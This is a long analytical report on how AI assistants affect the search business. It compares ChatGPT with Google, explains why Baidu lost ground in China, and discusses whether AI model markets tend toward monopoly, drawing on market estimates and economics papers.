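In November 2026 Fry said that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached roughly a fifth of Google's. Eleven months earlier, Indig (2025) had reported a claim of about 10 percent. Fry also said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, but Ehsan (2026) points out in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* that Altman had already given the higher figure in September.

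Fry described a search in two ways. He first said that a search happens "every time you ask a question and go search the web", and also that it is basically anything for which people would traditionally have used a search engine. Only the second definition includes a question about the meaning of a word when ChatGPT answers it from what it learned in training, as it often does. OpenAI's count apparently follows the first, since it excludes requests such as defining a term.

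That exclusion makes ChatGPT look smaller, because Google counts searches like "define kludge". But ChatGPT often searches the web when users haven't asked it to, which makes it look larger, since some of those users would not have gone to Google. Google's total also includes millions of people who type "facebook" to reach Facebook, and few people use ChatGPT that way. One long question to ChatGPT may replace five short Google searches, or lead to five follow-up questions that nobody would have typed into a search box.

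Fry also gave no figure for Google and didn't specify a period or region. Ehsan lists several outside estimates, and Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT's Search Marketing Share vs Google* (2024) includes an earlier one by the market researcher Rand Fishkin. The table gives ChatGPT's volume as a percentage of Google's.

| Estimate | Date | ChatGPT relative to Google | What it counts for ChatGPT |
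|---|---|---|---|
| Rand Fishkin | October 2024 | 5 | Every prompt on the web, but none in apps |
| Ahrefs, raw ratio | July 2025 | 18 | Every prompt, including coding and writing |
| Ahrefs, adjusted | February 2026 | 12 | Prompts that resemble ordinary searches |
| seoClarity | Undated | 7.5 | Not stated |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | about 20 | Requests that set off a web search |

On a rough calculation, OpenAI's claim seems high but isn't impossible. Google handles at least 13.7 billion searches a day. A fifth of that is about 2.7 billion, or 16 a week for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. In July 2025, ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users, who sent it 2.5 billion prompts of every kind a day, or 25 a week each. If people use ChatGPT as much as they did then, almost two thirds of all prompts would now have to set off a web search. But ChatGPT searches more readily than it used to,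 and people may be using it more.

Even seoClarity's estimate of 7.5 percent puts ChatGPT ahead of Bing, which has about 5 percent of the market. But OpenAI still makes far less money than Google. When ChatGPT Search launched, it had no ads, and OpenAI said it had no plans for any. OpenAI has since started selling them, and Fry says that its advertising reached an annual rate of more than a billion dollars within 200 days. Google's search revenue is running at about $253 billion a year. By its own count, OpenAI has a fifth of the queries, but its advertising revenue is about 0.4 percent of Google's. It also earns money from subscriptions.

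### Google puts AI into its own search engine

Google added AI to its search engine in steps, starting where it had least to lose. AI Overviews, short summaries that appear above the links, came first. In 2025 Google added AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions in conversation. It reached most of the world on August 21 of that year, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026). By May 2026, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than a billion. That month Google redesigned its search page to make AI Mode part of the main search engine. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the two products as "one seamless search experience" in his remarks for the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

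The cost of AI answers was less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2023. The journalist John Battelle had doubted that Google could afford to offer a chatbot to all its search users. In *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* (Battelle, 2026), he admits that he underestimated Google's engineers. AI Mode runs on Google's Flash models, which are built for quick tasks and cost far less to run than the most capable models.

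AI answers reduce clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 people through almost 69,000 different searches in a month. They clicked on a result in 15 percent of visits to pages without an AI Overview and 8 percent of visits to pages with one. This comparison alone can't prove that AI Overviews caused the difference, because Google shows them mostly for questions that can be answered briefly.

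Stephanie Wang and colleagues ran an experiment in March 2026, described in Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*. They randomly assigned 1,100 Americans who used Chrome and mostly searched on Google to ordinary Google, Google without AI Overviews, or Google with every search sent to AI Mode. After a week, the share of searches that led to a click on another website was 18.8 percentage points lower with AI Mode than with ordinary Google. The software used to hide AI Overviews missed about half of them after Google changed its page, but among people for whom it worked, the share was 8.8 points higher than with ordinary Google.

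People in the AI Mode group also began about 0.9 fewer search sessions a day, from an average of 4. They rated Google lower for trust and satisfaction, and more of them tried Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo. Some complained that they couldn't get to a particular website because AI Mode described the site instead of taking them there. The experiment made everyone in the group use AI Mode for every search, so the results are weak evidence about people who choose it for questions that suit it. They do suggest that Google was wise to keep the links.

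Google's financial results show both sides of the replacement effect. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that revenue from "Search and other" rose 12 percent to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that Pichai said queries were growing faster than at any time in five years. But that revenue growth had slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter and 17 percent in the second. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, explained that "monetization in AI Mode is lower", meaning Google earns less advertising money per query there. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent the next day.

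Google reported to regulators that clicks on ads rose 8 percent and the average price per click rose 4 percent, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Together, these increases account for the 12 percent growth in ad revenue (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). Google doesn't publish its query growth, so nobody outside the company can calculate revenue per query. If queries grew by more than 12 percent, Google earned less from each one than a year before.

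The decline could become serious as AI Mode grows. Suppose an ordinary search brings in six cents and an AI Mode query brings in three (the second number is invented). Average revenue per query would be 5.7 cents if AI Mode handled a tenth of all queries and 4.5 cents if it handled half. At 4.5 cents, Google would need a third more queries to earn as much as it would from ordinary searches alone. It could also close the gap with new kinds of ads, which it began testing in AI Mode in May.

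So far, Google has avoided the worst of the innovator's dilemma. It introduced a product that earns less per query, but its quarterly search revenue still rose by $6.8 billion from a year earlier. That increase is larger than Bing's entire gain since 2023, which might be worth $4 billion a year. But Google's delay gave OpenAI time to build a product with more than a billion users, and Google's share of the search market doesn't reflect that loss.

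### Has AI replaced search?

In early 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that traditional search volume would fall 25 percent by 2026 as people turned to chatbots. Kantrowitz (2024), in *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?*, thought the prediction was aggressive because Bing's chatbot had gained so little. Google's record number of queries shows no such fall, but Google hasn't said how it counts queries in AI Mode. If each follow-up question counts as a new query, the total can rise while people run fewer separate searches.

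The most popular evidence that AI has not replaced search comes from the web analytics company Similarweb. In September 2025, 95 percent of ChatGPT's users also used Google. That share was the same in May 2026, although visits to AI websites had grown by 70 percent in a year. Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?* argues that the overlap would shrink if people were leaving Google, and concludes that they are adding AI to their search habits instead.

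The 95 percent overlap between ChatGPT and Google users shows only that few people have given up Google completely. As Search Engine Journal points out, a person who makes one Google search in a month still counts as a Google user. The overlap could stay at 95 percent even if every ChatGPT user cut their Google searches by 90 percent, so measuring how far ChatGPT has replaced Google requires counting searches rather than users.

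*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses records of American households' desktop computer activity from October 2024 to July 2025 to measure how web searching changed after households began using ChatGPT. It first compares 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly with households that would begin later. Before starting, the 1,008 households made about 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo. In the first four weeks of use, they made about nine more searches a week than the comparison group. After five months, they made about 14 fewer, a drop of 39 percent.

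This doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the drop. People may start using ChatGPT when they have a new project or are looking for a job, which would also make them search more for a while and less later. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change whose timing users didn't choose. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI gave people without an account access to ChatGPT Search. The study compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT.

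The estimated average effect of access to ChatGPT Search on the number of ordinary searches is zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of almost four searches a week. An earlier version of the study compared ChatGPT users with households that didn't use AI at all and found a fall of 9.4 percent, so the result depends a lot on the comparison group.

Households that had searched little beforehand did cut back, by 3.7 searches a week, or 36 percent. Shi and colleagues suggest that these households more often searched for answers, such as the solution to a maths problem, whereas heavy searchers more often wanted to reach a site such as YouTube or Reddit. That explanation is sensible, but the size of the effect is hard to believe, because ChatGPT use in these households rose by only one session every nine weeks. Each additional session would have had to replace 34 searches.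 ChatGPT's access to the web may also have made existing sessions more useful, and some of the extra use may have been on phones, which the data don't cover. The marketing firm Graphite estimates that 83 percent of ChatGPT use takes place in mobile apps.

Individual households can search much less without visibly affecting Google's total. Search Engine Land's *Nearly all ChatGPT users still rely on Google* reports that 14.3 percent of Google's users visited ChatGPT in August 2025. If these users had previously searched as much as everyone else and then all cut their searches by 39 percent, Google would have lost 5.6 percent of its searches. Ordinary growth could easily make up for that. ChatGPT has more users now, so the same reduction per person would remove a larger share of Google's searches.

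AI has therefore probably replaced some searches, mainly those that a written answer can settle, while increasing the total number of queries people make across Google and ChatGPT. Google's queries are at a record, and people now also ask ChatGPT a great many questions. The evidence for growth is stronger than the evidence for replacement, because growth shows up in the totals, while estimates of replacement depend on guessing how much people would have searched without ChatGPT.

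Chatbots and search engines are also becoming harder to tell apart. A regular report on AI use stopped comparing the two in November 2026 because the comparison was no longer reliable (Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*). A question typed into Google's AI Mode is both a Google search and a conversation with a chatbot. Which company answers the question matters less to the websites that used to receive the clicks. In Shi and colleagues' data, 31 percent of Google searches led to a visit to another website, compared with 5 percent of ChatGPT sessions, and AI Mode moves Google closer to ChatGPT in this respect.

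## Why did Baidu lose ground in China while Google kept growing?

When AI answers arrived, Baidu, like Google, was an established market leader. It had been China's leading search engine for about two decades and made its money mainly from advertising. Google hardly competed with it there, because the Chinese government blocks Google. Both companies had a profitable business to protect, and both put written answers above their links. Yet in the third quarter of 2026, Google's search revenue was 12 percent higher than a year before, and Baidu's advertising revenue was 22 percent lower.

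### How Ernie Bot lost its lead

Baidu reacted quickly to ChatGPT. It launched its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and had put more than 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) into AI by late 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss in Third Quarter*. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, which left the market open to Chinese chatbots. Dow Jones' *Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver* (2026) calls Ernie Bot the first real Chinese rival to ChatGPT. Baidu opened it to the public in August 2023 and reported 100 million users by the end of that year.

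In November 2023 Baidu began charging 59.9 yuan (about $8) a month for the version of Ernie Bot with its best model, Ernie 4.0. A version with an older model stayed free. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, offered its assistant Doubao for free. An assistant is an experience good, meaning that people learn its quality by using it. Most people who tried Ernie Bot used the free version, so they judged Baidu by its weaker model. By late 2024 Doubao had overtaken Ernie Bot.

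In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free app with a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's, and let anyone download the model. Within weeks, Baidu announced that Ernie Bot would become free in April and added DeepSeek's model to its search engine. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, put the same model into its assistant, Yuanbao. Alibaba, which owns the shopping app Taobao, launched an assistant app named after its Qwen models in November 2025.

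The fee can explain only part of Ernie Bot's decline. Doubao kept growing after Ernie Bot became free, and it has kept growing since adding its own paid version.

### Where Chinese users went

QuestMobile, a Chinese market research company, counted 419 million monthly users of Doubao in September 2026, 158 million of Qwen and 123 million of DeepSeek (杨, 2026, *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*). In June, the figures were 382 million, 167 million and 130 million (凤凰网科技, 2026, *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜*). Doubao gained 37 million users in those three months, while Qwen lost 9 million and DeepSeek lost 7 million. Doubao's lead is proportionally larger in daily use, with 181 million users on September 30 against Qwen's 29 million.

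At least 77 million people used more than one of the three assistants that month, since the three audiences add up to 700 million but only 546 million people used any standalone AI app. QuestMobile nevertheless considers the competition to be the AI app people turn to first nearly over, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026).

Baidu's entry in QuestMobile's top ten is an office assistant in tenth place, with just under 10 million users. This ranking understates how many people use Baidu's AI, because most of them use it through the search engine. Baidu (2025) reports that roughly 70 percent of its mobile result pages contained AI-generated content in October 2025. The Baidu app still has more monthly users than Doubao, but its total fell from 655 million in the first quarter of 2026 to 644 million in the second and 604 million in September, according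 to the financial publication 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026).

快马财媒 thinks these users left for Doubao, Yuanbao and the social app Xiaohongshu. The totals are consistent with that but can't prove it, because they don't track individual users. People are also using search apps less overall. In QuestMobile's data, the average user of a search app opened it 21.7 percent less often than in August 2025 and spent 17.2 percent less time in it.

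### Baidu's third quarter of 2026

Baidu (2026) published its third-quarter results on November 16. The newspaper 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026) gives the main figures:

| | Third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Online marketing (advertising) revenue | 11.9 billion yuan | −22% |
| AI-native marketing revenue | 2.4 billion yuan | −15% |
| AI cloud infrastructure revenue | 8.2 billion yuan | +94% |
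| Monthly users of the Baidu app (September) | 604 million | −15% |

A year earlier the app had 708 million users. AI-native marketing covers products such as software agents and digital humans, which are computer-generated presenters. Revenue from AI-native marketing grew 262 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and Baidu called it a second source of growth. It was supposed to offset the decline in ordinary search ads, but it is now shrinking too.

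Revenue from Baidu's cloud business, which rents out computing power and access to AI models, grew by 4 billion yuan. Advertising revenue fell by 3.4 billion, so Baidu's total revenue hardly changed, but its profit fell. 凤凰网财经 calculates in *千亿市值互联网巨头，股价跌回五年前* (2026) that Baidu, excluding its video service iQiyi, kept 39.4 yuan of every 100 in revenue after direct costs, down from 47.3 a year before. Showing a search ad costs almost nothing, while supplying each customer with computing power requires chips, buildings and electricity.

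Baidu's AI business is growing, but it is not yet as profitable as search was. 快马财媒 puts the gross margin on Baidu's search ads at over 70 percent. At 70 percent, losing 3.4 billion yuan of advertising revenue cost Baidu roughly 2.4 billion in gross profit. Gross profit outside iQiyi fell by about 1.8 billion, so growth in cloud and other businesses replaced only about a quarter of the loss.

### When the advertising decline began

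Baidu's advertising business weakened before its app lost users. The Standard's *Baidu's net income declines* quotes Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, describing "ongoing weakness" in online marketing in the third quarter of 2024. A year later, advertising revenue fell 18 percent, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu Posts Record Revenue Decline as Ad Business Falters* (2025), although the app's audience grew by 1 percent.

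Advertising revenue per app user distinguishes the two stages. The 2024 figures are calculated from the growth rates Baidu reported a year later.

| Third quarter | Advertising revenue (billion yuan) | App users in September (millions) | Revenue per user (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 18.7 | about 701 | 26.6 |
| 2025 | 15.3 | 708 | 21.6 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | 604 | 19.7 |

In the first year Baidu kept its users but earned 19 percent less from each. In the second it lost 15 percent of its users and earned 9 percent less from each who remained. The per-user figures are crude because they divide advertising revenue by the number of app users, and some of that revenue comes from people who don't use the app, but the change between the two years is large. Any explanation has to account for both the first year's fall in revenue per user and the second year's loss of users.

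### How Baidu's position differed from Google's

| | Google | Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and browsers | Owns Android and Chrome, and pays Apple for the default in Safari | Controls no major phone system, and phone makers offer their own browsers and assistants |
| Content | Indexes most of the open web and owns YouTube | Cannot freely index much of what people post in rivals' apps |
| AI models | Gemini is among the strongest | Some investors think Ernie has fallen behind |
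| Main AI rivals | OpenAI, which started without an audience | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, each with an app that about a billion people use, and DeepSeek |
| Advertising market | More clicks on ads, at higher prices | Weak demand, which Baidu blames partly on the economy |
| AI answers | Added in steps, with ads | Added quickly, with short-term revenue a lower priority |

Baidu and Google differ in six ways, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. But the timing of Baidu's decline and how its various rivals fared make some explanations more convincing than others.

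#### The economy and the choice to earn less

Baidu attributes its falling marketing revenue to a difficult economy, changing competition, and its decision to put user experience before short-term revenue while it moves to AI search.

A weak economy alone doesn't seem to explain why Baidu's advertising revenue fell in 2025 while its number of users held steady, because it would also have hurt other companies that sell ads in China. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 21 percent in the third quarter of that year, so advertisers were still spending, but less of their money was going to Baidu.

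Baidu's third reason fits 2025 better. 快马财媒 explains that Baidu's AI puts a finished answer at the top of the page, so users read that and fewer of them click on the ads below. That would produce the pattern in the table, where Baidu has as many users as before but earns much less revenue from each. 凤凰网财经 therefore treats the decline as partly Baidu's own choice, and notes that Baidu has set no date for the decline to end.

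The same explanation is less necessary for 2026. If Baidu's remaining users opened its app about 22 percent less often, as users of search apps in general did, then total use of the app fell by about a third (0.85 × 0.78 ≈ 0.67). Advertising revenue fell by only 22 percent, so Baidu would have been earning more per visit than a year before. This estimate could be well off because it applies an average for all search apps to one of them. But Baidu also has an obvious reason to describe a loss as a strategy.

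Google also accepted lower revenue per query in AI Mode but made up for it with growing use, which a search engine that is losing users can't do.

#### Phones and locked-up content

Baidu never controlled China's phones, even when it dominated search, so this weakness can't have started its decline. It could have made the decline much faster once people had alternatives. Google benefits because many people never reconsider a default. But someone who gets answers from the Baidu app has to open it each time, and can open Doubao just as easily.

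Chinese phone makers have also kept the most valuable positions on their phones for their own apps. QuestMobile counted 783 million users of the phone makers' AI apps in September 2026. Some of these apps make suggestions before the phone's owner asks.

Baidu's problem with access to content is even older, as Taobao blocked its crawler in 2008. Much of what Chinese people write and film is now inside WeChat, Douyin and Xiaohongshu, where outside crawlers have limited access. This left links missing from search results, and it now makes AI assistants' answers poorer. The apps' owners have an advantage, since Yuanbao can draw on articles published in WeChat. That is a plausible reason for people to prefer the newer assistants, but the user totals can't confirm it, because Doubao and DeepSeek also lack WeChat's articles and both have more users than Yuanbao.

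#### Better models or bigger audiences?

凤凰网财经 cites a Reuters report that some investors fear Baidu has fallen behind Alibaba, DeepSeek and the startup Moonshot AI, partly because Ernie has not had a major upgrade. A preview of Ernie 5.5 Flash in November 2026 was received much less warmly than earlier versions. Baidu responds that the model ranks second among open models worldwide on a test of web programming.

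Baidu's rivals also had larger audiences for their products. QuestMobile counted 1.154 billion monthly users for WeChat in June 2026, 1.029 billion for Douyin and 983 million for Taobao, against 640 million for the Baidu app. Baidu reported 644 million for the app that quarter, which is some reason to trust QuestMobile's other figures. OpenAI had no comparable audience when it challenged Google. All of Baidu's apps together reached 1.101 billion people in June, only 0.4 percent fewer than a year before, according to 杨 (2026), in *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告*. But the apps of Douyin's owner reached 1.259 billion, up 7.8 percent.

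DeepSeek attracted more than 120 million users with a very good model and no existing audience. Yuanbao had WeChat behind it and could use DeepSeek's model as well as Tencent's own, yet QuestMobile ranks it below DeepSeek, and people open it 39 times a month on average, compared with 65 for DeepSeek and 72 for Doubao. Evidently, neither a huge audience nor access to a good model guarantees a popular assistant. Baidu also had both, with hundreds of millions of users and DeepSeek's model in its search engine from February 2025.

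Doubao was free, had a capable model of its own and belonged to a company with a billion-user app, while Baidu was charging for its best AI product. Google has not faced such a rival while having as weak a hold on phones as Baidu's. There is fairly good evidence that competition was a cause of Baidu's losses since late 2025, because the number of people using its app, the use of search apps and Baidu's advertising all fell while assistants grew. In the year before that, Baidu's app had not yet lost users, so the better explanations are that advertisers moved to other apps and AI answers displaced ads. Baidu's published figures don't show which of these cost it more.

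## Will one company dominate the market for AI models and assistants?

Doubao's lead in China and ChatGPT's lead worldwide could be the start of two winner-takes-all markets. But assistants are only the part of the AI industry that the public sees. An assistant runs on a model, which other companies can usually rent for their own products, and the model runs on specialised chips in data centres. A company can be strong in one of these layers and weak in another. Nvidia, for instance, sells most of the chips but has no popular assistant.

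### Why training costs favour a single supplier

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly, where one company can serve everyone more cheaply than two could. These models cost a lot to train but little to run. One model can also correct an essay, plan a holiday or find errors in a program, so its developer can spread the training cost over many uses as well as many users.

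Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and running it costs $2 per million tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Customers want 500 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime. A single supplier spends $1 billion on training and $1 billion on running the model, or $4 per million tokens. If two suppliers each train an equally good model and split the customers, each still pays the full $1 billion for training but sells only half as much, so the average cost rises to $6.

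| Training cost per model | Demand (trillion tokens) | Average cost with one supplier | Average cost with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 500 | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| $1 billion | 5,000 | $2.20 | $2.40 |
| $10 billion | 5,000 | $4.00 | $6.00 |

A second supplier raises the average cost by 50 percent in the small market but only 9 percent in the large one. In the last row, training costs have grown as fast as demand, so the single supplier's advantage returns to its original size. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, think the future of the market depends on which of the two grows faster, a question they leave open. They cite an estimate that spending on computing power for leading models had roughly tripled every year. If that continues and revenue grows more slowly, the market can support fewer and fewer developers.

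Competition on price can turn a cost advantage into a monopoly. Each supplier in the first row has spent $1 billion training its model and can't get that money back by leaving the market. If customers regard the models as interchangeable, each supplier gains by undercutting the other at any price above $2. The price falls toward $2, neither supplier earns back its $1 billion, and eventually one gives up. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of digital platforms, when many companies lost money until one or a few survived.

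In 2024 many observers thought that the leading AI companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. That year Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important reason for these deals.

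### Scarce inputs and faster research

A well-funded newcomer may still struggle to get enough chips and good researchers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for graphics processors in data centres, the chips that most AI developers use. Good researchers want to work where there are plenty of chips and other good researchers, so a new company has to pay extra to attract them.

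Text for training has also become harder to get. In one survey, 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers. Google, however, can train on YouTube, and xAI can train on posts from X. Developers can replace some of this text with AI-generated material, but generating it takes computing power, which increases demand for chips.

Some companies own several layers. Google designs its own chips, trains the Gemini models on them and puts Gemini into its search engine and office software. Owning several layers can help a company compete on price. Suppose that running a model costs $2, of which 50 cents is the chip maker's profit. A company that makes equally good chips for itself pays only $1.50. If a price war pushes the price down to $2, it still earns 50 cents, while rivals that buy their chips earn nothing.

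Customers can benefit when one company both develops AI models and supplies an input such as cloud computing, because the price includes one fewer company's profit margin. Korinek and Vipra worry more about such a company controlling something its rivals need. When they wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and was developing its own competing models.

Network effects, which helped concentrate many earlier technology markets, are weak among AI assistants. Korinek and Vipra point out that a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. Users' conversations provide some training data, but they aren't the main source of improvement.

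AI may have a different source of increasing returns, because models can help build their successors. A company whose internal model is better than its rivals' can do research faster, finish the next model sooner and increase its lead. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. In the extreme case, a company whose model could improve itself without human help might leave every competitor far behind and gain a very large monopoly.

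How strong this loop is depends on how much faster the leader becomes than the others. Suppose the leader's AI makes its research 50 percent faster, and the follower's slightly older AI makes its research 40 percent faster. In a year the leader makes 18 months of ordinary progress and the follower almost 17. The gap grows by a little over a month, and the follower can close it by copying that much of the leader's work. But if the leader's AI tripled its research speed while the follower's speedup stayed at 40 percent, the gap would grow by about 19 months a year, and the follower could hardly make that up by copying.

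### Why rivals have kept up

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI's GPT-4 as having a clear technological lead, but they revised that description within little more than a year. By November 2024, sixteen companies had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 in a popular comparison based on users' votes. OpenAI's best model was still first, but it beat the fourth-placed model in only about 58 percent of comparisons. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding.

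Several companies still compete at the top of the market. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on its index of many benchmarks. But when Epoch graded the models by hand on tasks from its own work, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. So models that look interchangeable on standard tests can differ considerably in use. Such differences make a price war less likely, because customers who need the better model won't switch to save a little money.

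Followers also spend less than the leader in the example. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones. A company that hosts one pays nothing for training and can sell at just over $2, while a single supplier that trains its own model needs to charge $4. Many customers don't need the newest model, so the leader can't charge them much more than the host does.

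Even a follower that trains its own model may do so cheaply, for example by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the answers of a larger one. If this cut the training cost to $100 million, a follower with a tenth of the market would have an average cost of $4, the same as a leader that spent $1 billion and served the whole market.

Better algorithms also reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time.

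That is much less than earlier trends implied. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Google used $130 million of computing to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. If such spending had kept tripling every year, a leading model would have cost almost $4 billion to train by 2026. But if a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (both round assumptions), 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. The final training run for many Claude models may therefore have cost about as much as Gemini Ultra's did three years earlier.

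This weakens the natural-monopoly argument but doesn't refute it. The final training run is only part of the fixed cost, because researchers first try many ideas that fail. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better algorithms help a follower only if it learns about them, and while most AI companies published their methods fairly freely before ChatGPT's release, competition has since made them more secretive.

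Open-weight models also depend on companies' willingness to keep giving them away. Meta released its Llama models this way partly because it earned its money from advertising and had started late. But in 2026 it launched a new model, Muse Spark, that people could not download.

### How much does Alphabet's spending matter?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in its October 2026 filing, including for chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Rijo also lists $130.5 billion of leases for data centres and energy that have not yet begun, and $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises to support other companies' data centres and power equipment.

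Only part of this spending is the cost of building a model. Much of the equipment will be used to answer customers' requests, and a company with twice as many requests needs roughly twice as many chips. That spending belongs to the $2 running cost in the example, which is the same for large and small suppliers. Spending on computing power for research and training is the only part that works like the $1 billion that favours a single supplier. Google also rents some of its capacity to other companies, including its competitor Anthropic.

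The commitments could still lead to concentration if demand is lower than expected. Suppose $1.50 of the $2 running cost pays for chips and buildings and 50 cents pays for electricity. A company that has already bought too many chips gains from selling at any price above 50 cents, so a price war could push prices well below $2. Alphabet could cover its losses with profits from search. A company that sold only AI would have to persuade investors to cover its losses, and one without data centres would probably have to rent them from a competitor.

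### How businesses choose models

Many companies pay by the token to use AI models in their own software. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade using data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft, and a third also works for Amazon.

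The leading company on OpenRouter changed repeatedly in 2025. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at half early in the year, Google had just over 40 percent by midyear, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing a coding model in August. The ten most popular models in December, none of which existed in February, accounted for about 60 percent of use.

Such rapid turnover is good for customers but expensive for developers. If a rival overtakes the single supplier's model after the supplier has sold half of the expected 500 trillion tokens, the supplier's average cost rises from $4 to $6. Companies that can afford to frequently train new models have an advantage, so fast turnover doesn't guarantee that many companies will survive.

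Individual firms tend to use mostly one model at a time. The share that used more than one model in a month grew from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of these firms sent more than 90 percent of their requests to a single model, which suggests that they were mainly trying out the others. The other models may also have come from the same supplier, because almost all the widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's.

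New models also attract customers in different ways. When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, it mostly replaced older versions, so Anthropic's customers evidently saw something in Sonnet that they didn't expect from its competitors. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's coding model gained a lot of use without immediately reducing the use of other models.

#### What happens to prices

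The price of a given level of ability has fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues found that a model as capable as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years, and a later version of the paper, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, gives a similar figure. But the companies with the best closed models rarely cut their prices, and usually release a better model at about the same price as the old one.

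*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found the same difference between cheap and expensive models. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but showed no clear trend for the most capable models. Competition therefore seems to remove most of the profit from last year's models while leaving a margin on the newest ones.

Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* explains why a closed-model company might cut prices in response to cheap rivals. Customers with simple needs leave for an open-weight model, and those with demanding needs stay for the best model. The customers in between might do either, so the company cuts prices mainly for them.

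Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar test scores, but they don't dominate the market. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December, according to detailed figures from Demirer and colleagues, although the paper's introduction says the share stayed below 30 percent throughout. Customers who pay ten times as much for a closed model may be getting quality that the tests don't measure, or they may care about privacy, support or a familiar name.

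Even copies of the same model aren't perfect substitutes. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same model and tentatively estimated that a host which cuts its price by 10 percent gains a little over 10 percent in use. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) offers a likely reason why customers don't all switch to the cheapest copy. It found that some hosts' copies did almost normally on a test of knowledge but worse on programming and very badly on multi-step reasoning. Higher prices went with faster answers but were a poor guide to quality, which makes hosting an experience good, like search.

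*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found almost no relationship between a model's price and how much people used it, and concludes that leading companies can charge high prices for important work. That may be right, but expensive models are also better on average, so the pattern doesn't show how many customers would leave if a company raised the price of the same model.

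OpenRouter's customers also choose a service that makes switching easy. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, and that companies that have already tested a model inside their own systems switch more slowly. Even in that part of the market, the lead seems to have changed. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose AI products used OpenAI's models, received 69 percent of spending on generative AI. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) describes a survey in which Anthropic had about a third of the business market by early 2026, OpenAI a quarter and Google a fifth. The two estimates measure different things, and the investment firm behind the survey owns part of Anthropic.

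### How customers' own experience can tie them to a model

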